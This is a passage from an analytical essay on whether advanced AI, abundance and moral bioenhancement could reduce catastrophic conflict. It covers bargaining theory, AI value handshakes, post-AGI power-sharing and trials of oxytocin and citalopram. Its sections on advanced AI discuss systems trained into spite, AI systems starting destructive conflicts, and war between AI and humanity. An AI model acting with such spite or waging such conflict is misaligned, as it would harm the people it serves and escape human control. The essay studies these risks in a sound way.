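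Abundance does not remove this motive, and the way states reach abundance may strengthen it. The first country to build a superintelligent machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that no coalition could resist it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance of this at more than half if one country builds the machine alone. Other countries would then be in the position of the weaker side in the bottom row of the table, or a worse one. The essay argues that they could live with a rival's superintelligence, and would benefit greatly from it, if the rival could guarantee that it would share the benefits and respect their independence.

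AI might supply such a guarantee. Clifton and colleagues describe a "value handshake", in which rival AI systems jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The essay on the AI race mentions using lie detectors on leaders and building AI systems that refuse to help their own country subdue others. Each of these would have to keep working even after one side became dominant and had both the means and a reason to disable it.

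Technological maturity would help here because no state could overtake the others by inventing new technology. The balance of power could still shift if one state gathered energy, territory or machines faster than its rivals, but such growth is easier to see coming than a secret breakthrough.

### The safe first strike

Even when the balance of power is stable, states may fight if attacking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't build trust either, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

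In the earlier example of a single prize of 100, war costs each side 10. If the stronger side wins 75 per cent of the time when it strikes first but only 45 per cent when the other side does, it can expect 65 from attacking first, so it will accept no less in peace. The weaker side would win 55 per cent of the time by attacking first, so it will accept no less than 45. These demands add up to 110, so no peaceful split satisfies both. If striking first shifted the stronger side's 60 per cent odds by only 5 points either way, instead of 15, both sides would accept any split that gave the stronger side between 55 and 65.

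Bostrom's "safe first strike" is an extreme case of this, in which the side that strikes first destroys the other and escapes almost unharmed. The Cold War could have been like this if submarines had been easy to track, if one nuclear explosion could have wrecked other warheads over a much wider area, and if nobody could have detected a launch in time to respond. Bostrom quotes a former American commander who said the United States once knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Bostrom adds that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten to undermine deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals.

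Mutual fear could start such a war even if neither side wanted one. Suppose each government values peace at 100, being struck first at 0, and striking first at 80, because the attacker survives in a damaged world. Both prefer peace, but a government that sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the other is about to strike does better to strike first. If striking first is safer, and so worth 95, a chance of just over 5 per cent is enough. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more reason for suspicion.

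Bostrom thinks the situation would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. That is surely right, but each would also need to know how the other feels and expect that feeling to outlast the next election or coup. Fearon doubts that two states that both prefer peace would fail to arrange it, since they can talk to each other. But talking reassures them only if a would-be attacker could not convincingly say the same things, so an AI system that could verify intentions would be valuable.

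Historically, first-strike advantages seem to have seldom caused war by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently had extreme beliefs about the value of attacking first, Fearon finds no sign that they thought war inevitable for that reason, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes more dangerous by narrowing the bargaining range. But no power in 1914 could destroy another within hours, so the case is weaker evidence about Bostrom's extreme version.

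At technological maturity, the danger of war would depend on whether states could still hide or protect enough weapons to retaliate, which physics might or might not allow. Wealth would reduce the danger only if states could use it to hide their weapons better.

### Prizes that growth does not enlarge

Some disputes concern things that nobody can make more of, such as a holy site or a throne. Fearon thinks that states could in principle share even these, through payments, concessions on other matters, taking turns or drawing lots. Sicilian Mafia bosses have apparently avoided war by using lotteries to allocate building contracts among families. Fearon says that states often find such arrangements difficult or impossible in practice, and he blames domestic politics more than the nature of the prize. For example, a quarrel over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, but people at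 home would not have accepted two kings taking turns, because it would have broken too many conventions. Powell (2006) argues that prizes that cannot be divided are another case of the commitment problem, because the loser of a lottery can still choose to fight. An AI system that reliably enforced the result would solve that problem, but it would not make sharing more acceptable to people at home.

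Status is harder to share, because one state can rise in rank only if another falls. If each side in the original bargain cares only about how far it comes out ahead of the other, the equal costs of war cancel out and no longer deter either side. The range of acceptable splits then shrinks from 50–70 to only 60. Drexler suggests that great wealth would soften such rivalry, since the poorest could live very well even if others remained far richer. He concedes that a desire for power over other people would still be a problem.

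An ideology can seek control over how other people live, which economic growth does not provide. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that opponents can still often trade. Deep ecologists and animal welfarists, for example, may each gain by yielding on what matters less to them. But this approach fails with a movement that regards compromise itself as a betrayal. Revenge raises a similar difficulty, because the injured party may value punishment more than any compensation. Drexler himself expects the effects of old struggles over resources to persist indefinitely, even if the struggles ended.

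### Would advanced AI systems fight each other?

Clifton and colleagues think that if AI systems came to make the important decisions, they could still fight wars that left all of them worse off, even if they were highly intelligent and pursued their goals perfectly rationally. The researchers define costly conflict as an outcome to which every party would have preferred some available alternative.

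They see three reasons why the tools of disclosure and commitment might fail:

- Rivals in a hurry may put off making themselves transparent, because the work takes time and falling behind could be fatal.
- AI systems may learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect one another or to build trustworthy successors.
- A very complex civilisation's willingness to fight may be too hard to compute or verify, even with advanced technology.

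The first two reasons belong to the early years of advanced AI, while the third could persist at technological maturity.

Perfect tools would still not prevent incompatible commitments. In the original bargain, the stronger side might bind itself to accept no less than 65 and the weaker side to accept no less than 45. Each demand falls within the bargaining range, and each side may reasonably expect the other to yield. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, they have to fight. The better they are at keeping their word, the harder it is to back down. Clifton and colleagues suggest that systems could agree beforehand on a second round of bargaining for such cases. They also warn that partly improving credibility could make matters worse by making threats more tempting.

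Training might also make AI systems spiteful. If developers select a system for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, it has a reason to harm them even when it also harms itself. Biologists have studied how evolution can favour spite in much the same way. Clifton and colleagues consider pure spite unlikely, but a weaker form would still narrow the range of bargains that both sides would accept. They propose removing the training conditions that reward spite. They also propose giving a system a "surrogate goal", so that it would react to a threat to simulate clouds, for example, as it would to a threat against something its owners value. An enemy could then threaten to simulate clouds instead, and no one would suffer if it carried out the threat.

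Conflict between AI systems and people could be harder to avoid. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory to systems with broadly human abilities and finds both of Fearon's main causes of war especially likely. The two sides would struggle to judge each other's strength, partly because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work. They would also struggle to make credible bargains, for instance because the balance of power between them could keep changing.

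### Dividing the future in advance

Some current work treats uncertainty about who will win as a reason to make peace early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, the other will fall to 1, and each is equally likely to win. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share equally would give each 5,000.

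The two sides have to make the deal before the race is decided. On Forethought's figures, an even split appeals to both only while each side's chance of winning is between roughly 8 and 92 per cent. A likely winner would want a larger share, and a certain winner would have no selfish reason to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on preparing for very rapid AI progress, also argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them beforehand, and warns that leaders may have little time once progress speeds up. If history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

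The appeal of the bargain also depends on what the parties want. Someone who always wants more, for example to create as many happy beings as possible, may regard 10,000 units as twice as good as 5,000. For such a person the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, very slightly more than the equal share. Abundance does not weaken this motive, because each additional unit is as valuable as the first. Such a person would still have reason to make a deal only because the contest uses up resources and is dangerous.

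Forethought considers agreements between major powers the most promising of the early deals it examines, but also the hardest to bring about. A state that becomes sure of winning has a strong incentive to break its word, and sanctions do little to deter a power that can defeat everyone who imposes them. Forethought's main suggestion is that the rivals grow at the same pace and watch each other closely enough to respond to small violations before anyone can commit a decisive one. They might even have to limit their defences, as the superpowers did when they restricted missile shields, so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation. Under such an agreement, peace would still depend partly on each side's ability to do the other terrible harm.

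## Could biotechnology remove the wish to destroy?

Biotechnology might change what people want, whereas treaties and deterrence only change what they gain from violence. Proposals range from drugs that doctors already prescribe to a complete redesign of human emotion.

### Ways to change a motive

David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) proposes the most ambitious plan, which is to abolish suffering in three stages. The first strengthens the brain's dopamine system, which handles reward. The second enhances serotonin, a chemical messenger linked to calm and well-being. The third uses gene therapy to permanently remove the genetic basis of suffering. Pearce describes the result as a motivational system based on "heritable gradients of bliss", in which people would still prefer some things to others but would never feel bad.

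Using biotechnology to end suffering would remove some motives for mass killing. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) argues that idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than misanthropes, death cults or unstable dictators. He means compassionate people who think life contains too much suffering to continue, and who know how to make a bioweapon. If nobody suffered, these idealists would lose their reason to act. But a blissful person could still want to rule the world, or believe that God had ordered a massacre.

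Pearce therefore wants to increase empathy as well. He considers safe, lifelong versions of MDMA (ecstasy), higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, and a general form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people who see someone hurt may feel pain themselves. He thinks the last would make deliberate cruelty almost biologically impossible. It might do less to stop someone who releases a virus and never sees the victims.

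Parents could also select embryos, with a clinic fertilising several eggs, testing the embryos' DNA and implanting one with a low genetic score for cruelty or callousness. This would have to change the personalities of a whole generation, and it would not affect anyone already alive. Drugs that increase empathy or reduce aggression could reach living adults, but would have to keep working for as long as the danger lasted. Electrodes or implants could act on the brain directly, but they would have to detect and alter particular desires or intentions to do more than calm people in general, and nobody can do that today.

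Much everyday violence is impulsive, but engineering a pathogen takes patience. An anti-aggression drug that stops a man from starting fights may have no effect on someone who has calmly planned an attack for two years.

### What the trials found

Oxytocin has attracted the most hope. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the standard test, a game in which an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenter triples the money, and the stranger decides how much to send back. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave investors a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo. Of the 29 who took oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who took the placebo.

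Later studies did not confirm this. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a survey of the evidence, cites a 2015 review that found six failed attempts to replicate the finding. The senior author of the 2005 study then helped run a much larger trial, with 677 participants and a published analysis plan. In 2020, he and his colleagues concluded that the simple hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

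Oxytocin's effect on a second measure of trust, the envelope task, also failed to replicate. In this task, participants put confidential information about themselves in an envelope, and researchers record how securely they close it. One study had found a very large effect, but Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues repeated the experiment twice in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015) and found no significant effect either time. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

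Oxytocin might still help people read each other's feelings, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, 30 people judged emotions from 36 photographs of eyes and got about 27 right after oxytocin, compared with 26 after a placebo. A later meta-analysis found no effect of oxytocin on scores in this test.

The hormone may have more influence on guilt. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* describes a registered, placebo-controlled trial with 180 adults. Those who took oxytocin reported more guilt and shame about scenarios in which they deliberately harmed someone, and were less willing to endorse harming people for a greater good. Such an effect is closer to what might restrain someone who would cause mass harm in the belief that it would save the world. But the trial measured feelings and judgements about imaginary cases, and the history of the trust experiments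 is a reason to wait for replications.

Drugs that act on serotonin have changed choices with real consequences. In 2015, Molly Crockett and colleagues let volunteers give up money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. People on a placebo gave up about 44 pence to spare the stranger one shock, while people on a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant, gave up about 73 pence. Those on citalopram also paid more to spare themselves, so the drug seems to have made them more averse to pain, whoever felt it.

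Work on direct brain intervention is at an earlier stage. In a 2018 trial, Olivia Choy and colleagues passed a weak current through the front of participants' heads for 20 minutes. A day later, those who had received the current said they were less likely to commit an assault described in a story than those given a sham treatment. The trial had 81 participants, and what people say about a story is weak evidence of what they would do.

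These experiments show at most that a drug or an electric current can slightly shift the feelings and choices of ordinary volunteers for a short time. None tested people who wanted to kill on a large scale, and a direct test is hardly possible. By the rule of three, a trial that treated three million people and found no would-be destroyer among them would show only that the rate was probably below one in a million, which is not much lower than Bostrom's guess for untreated people.

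Recent work has moved towards psychedelics and ethics. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* discusses psychedelics, virtual reality and AI systems that question the user like Socrates, all as voluntary aids to moral reflection. In January 2025, Streicher, Register and colleagues published *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan for a review of the ethical arguments about such drugs. A review of those arguments would not show whether the drugs make anyone less dangerous.

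### Can anyone predict who is dangerous?

Selecting embryos or screening adults requires a way to recognise the traits behind mass killing. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann focus on four: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have had several of these traits to a high degree.

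Althaus and Baumann cite estimates that genetic differences account for about 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality, and the environment siblings share for 5 to 25 per cent. The remaining 35 to 55 per cent includes chance events and measurement errors, which nobody can easily influence. These figures describe differences across a population, so they don't mean that a laboratory can determine a person's character from their DNA. A genetic score adds up the small effects of many separate variants, and Althaus and Baumann say this additive part of heritability is low for personality. They also say genetic studies of personality remain fairly weak even with millions of participants.

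One proposal is to avoid embryos whose scores for dark traits fall in the top 1 per cent, which would hardly change the average personality. How well this works depends on how much of the variation in malevolence the score captures. Suppose malevolence follows a bell curve and the people who wish to destroy are the most malevolent one in a million. A score that captured 5 per cent of the variation would have flagged only about a tenth of them as embryos. One that captured 30 per cent, the lower estimate of the total genetic contribution, would have flagged about two thirds.

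Few parents could use such a score. Althaus and Baumann report that 2 to 8 per cent of babies in several Western countries are conceived by in vitro fertilisation. Even if clinics there tested every embryo, more than nine births in ten would go unscreened. More advanced methods, such as writing a human genome from scratch, could in theory go much further.

Dark traits are far more common among adults than attempts at mass murder. The essay *What is malevolence?* puts the prevalence of psychopathy at about 2 per cent or more. That is 160 million people worldwide, compared with the 8,000 destroyers implied by a rate of one in a million. Even if every destroyer were a psychopath, only one psychopath in 20,000 would be a destroyer. In a survey the essay reports, over 16 per cent of more than 37,000 respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to suffer too,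 but almost none of those who agreed will ever attempt mass murder.

The worst cases are also the hardest to find. Psychologists mostly study people who have gone to prison or sought treatment, but a clever, self-controlled sadist avoids both and can lie on a questionnaire. Experienced judges of character also make mistakes. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann would like tests that people cannot fake, perhaps brain scans that detect pleasure at the sight of others' pain. But scientists would have to develop such tests on known psychopaths, who may differ from those who avoid detection.

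Some people who wish to destroy may have no unusual traits. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* treats ideological fanaticism as a separate danger from malevolence, because fanatics may sincerely believe it is right to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers. A treatment that made such people more conscientious might make them more dangerous.

### Why halving the number of destroyers achieves so little

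The apocalyptic residual consists of people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom estimates that a treatment that halved this group would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Let R be the number of people who would use such a weapon, and N the number of users it takes to devastate civilisation. Civilisation is devastated if R is at least N. N is unknown in advance because nobody knows how powerful the weapon will be. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that N is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000.

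Halving R saves civilisation only if N lies between R/2 and R. If N is smaller, the remaining destroyers are still enough, and if it is larger, there were never enough. If each tenfold increase counts as one step, R/2 and R are log₁₀2, or about 0.3, steps apart. If the values of N that lead to disaster cover k steps, halving R removes 0.3/k of the risk. That is 10 per cent when k is three and 5 per cent when k is six, matching Bostrom's two figures. With 8,000 destroyers, k is about 3.9 and the reduction is just under 8 per cent.

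The table uses the same reasoning to show how large a cut would be needed with the five equally likely kinds of weapon from the surveillance example. Devastation is again set at 1.2 billion deaths.

| Deaths each destroyer can cause | Destroyers needed | Cut in a residual of 8,000 that would prevent devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | just over 85% |
| 10 million | 120 | just over 98.5% |
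| 100 million | 12 | over 99.8% |
| 1 billion | 2 | all but one person |
| everyone | 1 | 100% |

Halving the number of would-be destroyers would not prevent devastation in any of these cases, though it would halve the deaths from the weakest weapons if there were enough people left to kill. Using a genetic score to remove a tenth of the destroyers would reduce the risk by only about 1 per cent on Bostrom's assumptions.

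Bostrom's calculation and Sotos's formula fit different situations. In Sotos's formula, half as many actors means half the yearly risk, because each actor is very unlikely to act and most years pass without an attack. Bostrom considers people who will act as soon as they can. If thousands of them are ready, removing half makes little difference, but if there is probably not even one, halving the expected number roughly halves the danger.

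Changing or screening motives works better in small groups. If only 10,000 specialists could use a new weapon and one person in a million is a destroyer, the chance that the group contains one is about 1 per cent. Halving the share of destroyers reduces that chance to about 0.5 per cent. The real chance may be higher, since destroyers have a reason to join such groups. Bostrom thinks closer screening of laboratory staff could make a meaningful difference in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, before ordinary people learn to use it. The United States already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but other countries may have laxer rules. Current controls also focus on samples of microbes, though information may now be the greater danger.

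Leaders are an even smaller group. Bostrom thinks making a few powerful states more peace-loving would be difficult, but easier than converting almost every member of the apocalyptic residual. Candidates for high office also have a reason to accept tests that most people would refuse. Althaus and Baumann compare such tests to security clearances, for which officials already question applicants' former spouses and read their medical records.

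Greater kindness helps less when many people each do a little harm for profit. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a share of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He thinks a saving of under 1 per cent might tempt that many people. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, the change would protect civilisation only from acts that save between 1 and 2 per cent.

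### Who refuses, and who decides?

A voluntary treatment reaches only the people who want it, and someone who longs to end the world has little reason to have that wish removed. Suppose that 90 per cent of humanity accepts a perfect treatment, but half of the 8,000 destroyers refuse. The number of destroyers would fall by half, but the risk would fall by less than 8 per cent. If destroyers accepted as readily as everyone else, 800 would remain, and the risk would fall by about a quarter.

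Pearce thinks that most religious believers and people with traditional views of biology will not seek enhancement for themselves or their children, and that politics will have to manage human conflict for centuries in the meantime. He also warns that people given more oxytocin might be easy for untreated people to exploit, and might become more hostile to outsiders as they grew closer to their own group.

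The philosopher Masahiro Morioka argues that others could exploit people who take a moral treatment. He imagines six people in a lifeboat that holds five. The one who has taken the treatment jumps into the sea, and the five greedy ones survive. He adds that police officers full of empathy could not do their job in an emergency. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson answer that morality involves more than self-sacrifice, and that a good treatment might also strengthen a person's sense of justice and willingness to retaliate against wrongs. This answers Morioka's examples but makes the treatment harder to develop, because a drug would have to adjust several traits at once, by amounts that differ from person to person. People would still disagree about which wrongs deserve retaliation.

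Making the programme compulsory would stop people from refusing, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Althaus and Baumann worry that a government could label rebellion and independence as "antisocial tendencies" and breed them out. It could also declare its opponents psychopaths. The rulers might exempt themselves, and a population that had lost the ability to fight could not remove them. For such reasons, Althaus and Baumann think it is too early to campaign for genetic selection against malevolence, though they favour research into it. They also warn that large shifts in personality could backfire, for example by making people too trusting.

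### The freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris objects to moral bioenhancement even if it works. In a 2011 article, he quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that a person who cannot choose evil shows no virtue in doing good. He prefers reasoning and education, which leave the choice to the person.

Savulescu and Persson replied in 2012 with a thought experiment about the God Machine, a computer that monitors every human mind. People can think and do as they like, including telling lies and committing petty wrongs. But if someone forms an intention to do something gravely wrong, such as murder, the machine immediately changes that intention, and the person believes they changed their own mind. Anyone who never forms such an intention lives as they would have without the machine.

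The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even people with whom the machine never interferes are not really free, since it would have stopped them if they had chosen differently. Savulescu and colleagues accept that people under its control lack an important freedom, because they cannot commit grave wrongs, but say they may still be autonomous, meaning that they govern their own lives. They add that many philosophers think freedom is possible even if the laws of nature settle every choice in advance, and that anyone who believes this can accept the machine as well. But someone can share that belief and still object to being controlled by another agent with purposes of its own.

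A gentler treatment avoids much of this dispute. Savulescu and colleagues think a treatment most plausibly preserves autonomy when the person freely chooses it and it weakens a desire that was interfering with their self-government, as when a man who hates his violent urges asks for a drug to control them. They also argue that some treatments would help people learn from moral experience, much as steroids build strength only in people who train. Sparrow had objected that a reader of Tolstoy gains reasons for being less judgemental, while someone who takes a pill merely changes how they feel, but this objection would not apply to a drug that helped the reader understand Tolstoy.

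Treatments that people seek out to help them resist desires they reject are the least likely to stop a committed destroyer, who doesn't ask for help and may not reject his desire to destroy. A treatment that leaves people free to weigh reasons also leaves them free to reach a terrible conclusion. Savulescu and colleagues accept that a treatment could sometimes be justified even if it undermined autonomy. That is hard to deny when the alternative is the death of billions, and a person who lost only the ability to commit mass murder would lose very little of value.

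The stronger objection to the God Machine is that its builders would have to define "gravely wrong" for everyone, and whoever could change that definition could change what all of humanity is able to intend. Even if no one misused that power, the machine would not prevent accidents, or the slow harm that billions of people cause without intending to kill anyone. Savulescu and colleagues themselves tend to think that a significant risk of catastrophe from the malicious use of technology would remain after every acceptable social and biological improvement.

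## Must people become morally better as their power grows?

Humanity may need to become morally better to survive its own technology, even if drugs and genetic selection are doubtful ways to achieve this. Persson and Savulescu have argued since 2008 that it does, because human morality no longer matches human power.

### The mismatch argument

Over several papers and a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*, the argument took this form:

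- It is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent.
- Technology has increased the power to harm so much that people can now cause "ultimate harm", which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever.
- Evolution fitted human morality to small groups and the near future.
- Moral education works too slowly to make up the difference.
- Humanity therefore urgently needs moral enhancement, including by biological means if these turn out to be safe and effective.

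### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Persson and Savulescu argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013) that anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards because it lasts only while many conditions hold at once, and a killer needs to remove only one. The killer also takes away the victim's whole future, while a rescuer secures just one of the many things that future depends on.

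In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) finds absurd the premise that people can kill much faster than they can save. He cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 helped stop a man from blowing up a plane to Detroit with 290 people on board. That is about nine times the 32 people killed in the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, which Persson and Savulescu had used to support the premise. Harris adds that a vaccine that permanently ends a disease goes on saving lives every year.

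Persson and Savulescu reply that people can kill at any time but can save lives only when a threat arises. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, and its programme had to reach every country. Attackers who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill as many people as the programme saved, and do so far more quickly.

They have the stronger argument about single acts, but the claim is weaker when applied to whole technologies. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) write that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. Artificial nitrogen fertiliser, which helps feed roughly half of humanity, is a plausible counterexample. Farmers have to keep applying it every year, which fits the house-of-cards analogy, but the benefit is still enormous.

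A civilisation is also sturdier than a body because it has spares. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of destroying any given power station. A town with one station has a 10 per cent chance of losing its power. A town that can run on any one of five loses power only if all five attacks succeed, a 1 in 100,000 chance if the attacks are independent. Spares help much less against a pandemic or a nuclear winter, which can strike everywhere at once. The house of cards is therefore a fair picture of only some threats to civilisation.

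More than a billion people could kill a crowd with a car, and hardly any do. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 drivers do so each year, or about one in ten million. Society can tolerate that rate. But if each driver had a weapon that could end civilisation and showed the same restraint, such weapons would be used about twice a week. The ease of harming therefore matters mainly because it raises the standard of behaviour that people have to meet.

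### How bad is ultimate harm?

Ultimate harm is far worse than Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, because it would have to destroy all worthwhile life on the planet and prevent any from evolving again. Persson and Savulescu think a nuclear war could do this with existing weapons, but they are probably wrong. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released tens of thousands of times as much energy as all of today's nuclear weapons would, and life still recovered and human beings later evolved. A nuclear war could still kill billions, so the mismatch argument loses little if it uses Bostrom's threshold instead.

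Harris objects that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu answer that the rescuer saves it only until the next madman or asteroid threatens it. They argue that nobody can provide an "ultimate benefit" by ensuring that worthwhile life continues forever. Their answer fits the arithmetic of hazard rates, in which surviving one danger does not lower the chance of the next.

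### A morality for small groups

Human beings spent most of their history in groups of no more than about 150. Savulescu and Persson argue in *Moral Enhancement* (2012) that this has left people with habits of mind that now cause trouble. People care most about the near future and those close to them, feel worse about causing harm than about failing to help, and feel less responsible when many others contribute to the same result. *Summary of Unfit for the Future* adds that people cannot respond adequately to the suffering of large numbers.

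All these habits affect how people respond to climate change. Billions of people each add an amount of carbon dioxide too small to notice, and the worst effects will fall on people who live far away or are not yet born. Savulescu and Persson fear that democracy will make matters worse. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the better policy, the majority will choose it about 98 per cent of the time, but if a shared bias lowers each voter's chance to 49 per cent, that figure falls to about 2 per cent. Neither result is realistic, because real voters influence one another, but the example shows why even a slight shared bias worries Savulescu and Persson.

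These habits can change. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), cites the human rights movement as moral progress that needed no biological change. Harris says that education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced racism over the past hundred years. Persson and Savulescu suspect that tolerance often hides a hostility to outsiders that returns when resources run short, and point to Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Both sides could be right, since people may improve and later relapse, but repeated relapses would endanger a civilisation that needs to stay safe for a million years.

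### Have people become less violent?

Persson and Savulescu think that morals have improved little compared with technology since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, and they take this as a sign that moral education is too slow. Yet they also quote a calculation by the psychologist Steven Pinker that seems to be evidence against this view. If twentieth-century wars had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion people would have died instead of 100 million, a twentyfold difference that biotechnology did not cause.

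Pinker (2011) collects much more evidence of this kind in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Murder rates in Western Europe have fallen between tenfold and fiftyfold since the late Middle Ages. Worldwide, yearly deaths in battle fell from nearly 30 per 100,000 people during the Korean War to under 1 in the early 2000s. His figures for tribal societies are less reliable, because they come from a few peoples and burial sites that may not be typical. The European murder records are better, and few scholars dispute the direction of the trend.

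War is harder to judge because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so the average death toll of the wars that happen to have occurred can be far too low. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied wars over the past two thousand years and estimate that the true average is at least three times the observed one. They also found that the timing of very large wars doesn't depend on when the last one occurred, so a long peace doesn't make the next such war less likely. If wars on the scale of the two world wars came at random, once a century on average, there would be a 45 per cent chance of going 80 years without one, even if people had not improved at all.

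The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, which covers 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. He calculated that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could tell it apart from luck. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) were more hopeful in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*. They looked at battle deaths in wars of all sizes rather than mainly the largest ones, and found signs that wars between states became less deadly around the middle of the twentieth century. In 2024, however, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, more than in any other year since 1946.

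Everyday violence has clearly declined over the centuries, but nobody can yet say whether the risk of a great war has. That risk matters more here, because one such war could kill more people than centuries of murder. Persson and Savulescu similarly argue that fewer outbreaks of violence offer little comfort if a single one could be fatal. But their complaint then becomes that weapons have improved faster than morals, not that morals have improved very little. Murder may also have declined because of courts and police rather than because people became kinder, in which case the decline is weaker evidence about morals than either side supposes.

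### Everyone, or only the worst?

In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu worried mostly that even a tiny number of malevolent people could cause a disaster, so they wrote that moral enhancement would have to extend "to all of us". Harris pointed out that they expected enhancement to reduce malevolence, not eliminate it, so some risk would remain even if everyone took part.

A general moral improvement could still greatly reduce the number of dangerous people. Suppose again that malevolence follows a bell curve, with Bostrom's 8,000 destroyers at its far end. If everyone became kinder by one standard deviation, the average person would be kinder than about five-sixths of people are today, and only about 35 people would be as malevolent as those 8,000 are now. Even this large a change would fail against a weapon that one person can use. It might also miss people who are dangerous without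 being malevolent, such as a gentle idealist who has come to believe that humanity should end.

By 2024, Persson and Savulescu had shifted their attention to ordinary people. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued for optimism on the grounds that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu grant this but don't think it makes the future safe. They argue that mistakes and side effects are more likely to be harmful because there are more ways for things to go badly than well. People who favour themselves and those close to them will often harm strangers in the process, and a government might use nuclear weapons for the sake of power without valuing the deaths. They add that lost lives cannot be recovered and that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure.

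This later version of the argument does not depend on anyone intending harm, and it requires a different kind of improvement. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* separates dangers that people create on purpose, such as biological weapons, from dangers that grow because people are unwilling to change their behaviour, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The risk of deliberate destruction depends mainly on the worst people, but against climate change it is enough for most people to improve. If everyone caused equal emissions and the total had to fall by half, five sixths of people could achieve this by cutting theirs by 60 per cent, even if the rest did nothing.

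### Should science wait for morals?

The 2008 paper also claimed that scientific progress makes things worse in one respect until moral enhancement is available, and that drugs or genetic changes that made people cleverer would add to the danger. Fenton took this to imply that science should slow down, and replied that slowing down has its own dangers, because cleverer scientists might solve climate change in time and developing biological moral enhancement would itself require much more science.

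Fenton also thought that Persson and Savulescu undervalued what science offers. They had compared it to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. She answered that the gains look small only to people who already live well, and could be very large for someone with a serious disease or failing crops.

In their reply, *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), Persson and Savulescu defend giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. This strengthens the case for slowing research less than it might seem to, because slowing and continuing both carry such risks. A civilisation that slows its research may face fewer new weapons, but it also stays exposed for longer to natural pandemics and asteroids. Persson and Savulescu also suggest that technological development has been for the worse overall since around the middle of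 the twentieth century, when it first made ultimate harm possible, and that it will remain so until people can handle such power responsibly.

*The current debate* judges the reply largely successful but notes that it did not answer one of Fenton's main objections, that moral enhancement itself depends on scientific progress. Gordon and Ragonese similarly object in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that delaying cognitive enhancement would also threaten the development of moral enhancement. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu accept that it would make no sense to delay the science that moral enhancement needs. They want to continue with both kinds of enhancement and direct part of the research towards moral improvement. This position is much more reasonable and much less dramatic, since it amounts to a request for research funding.

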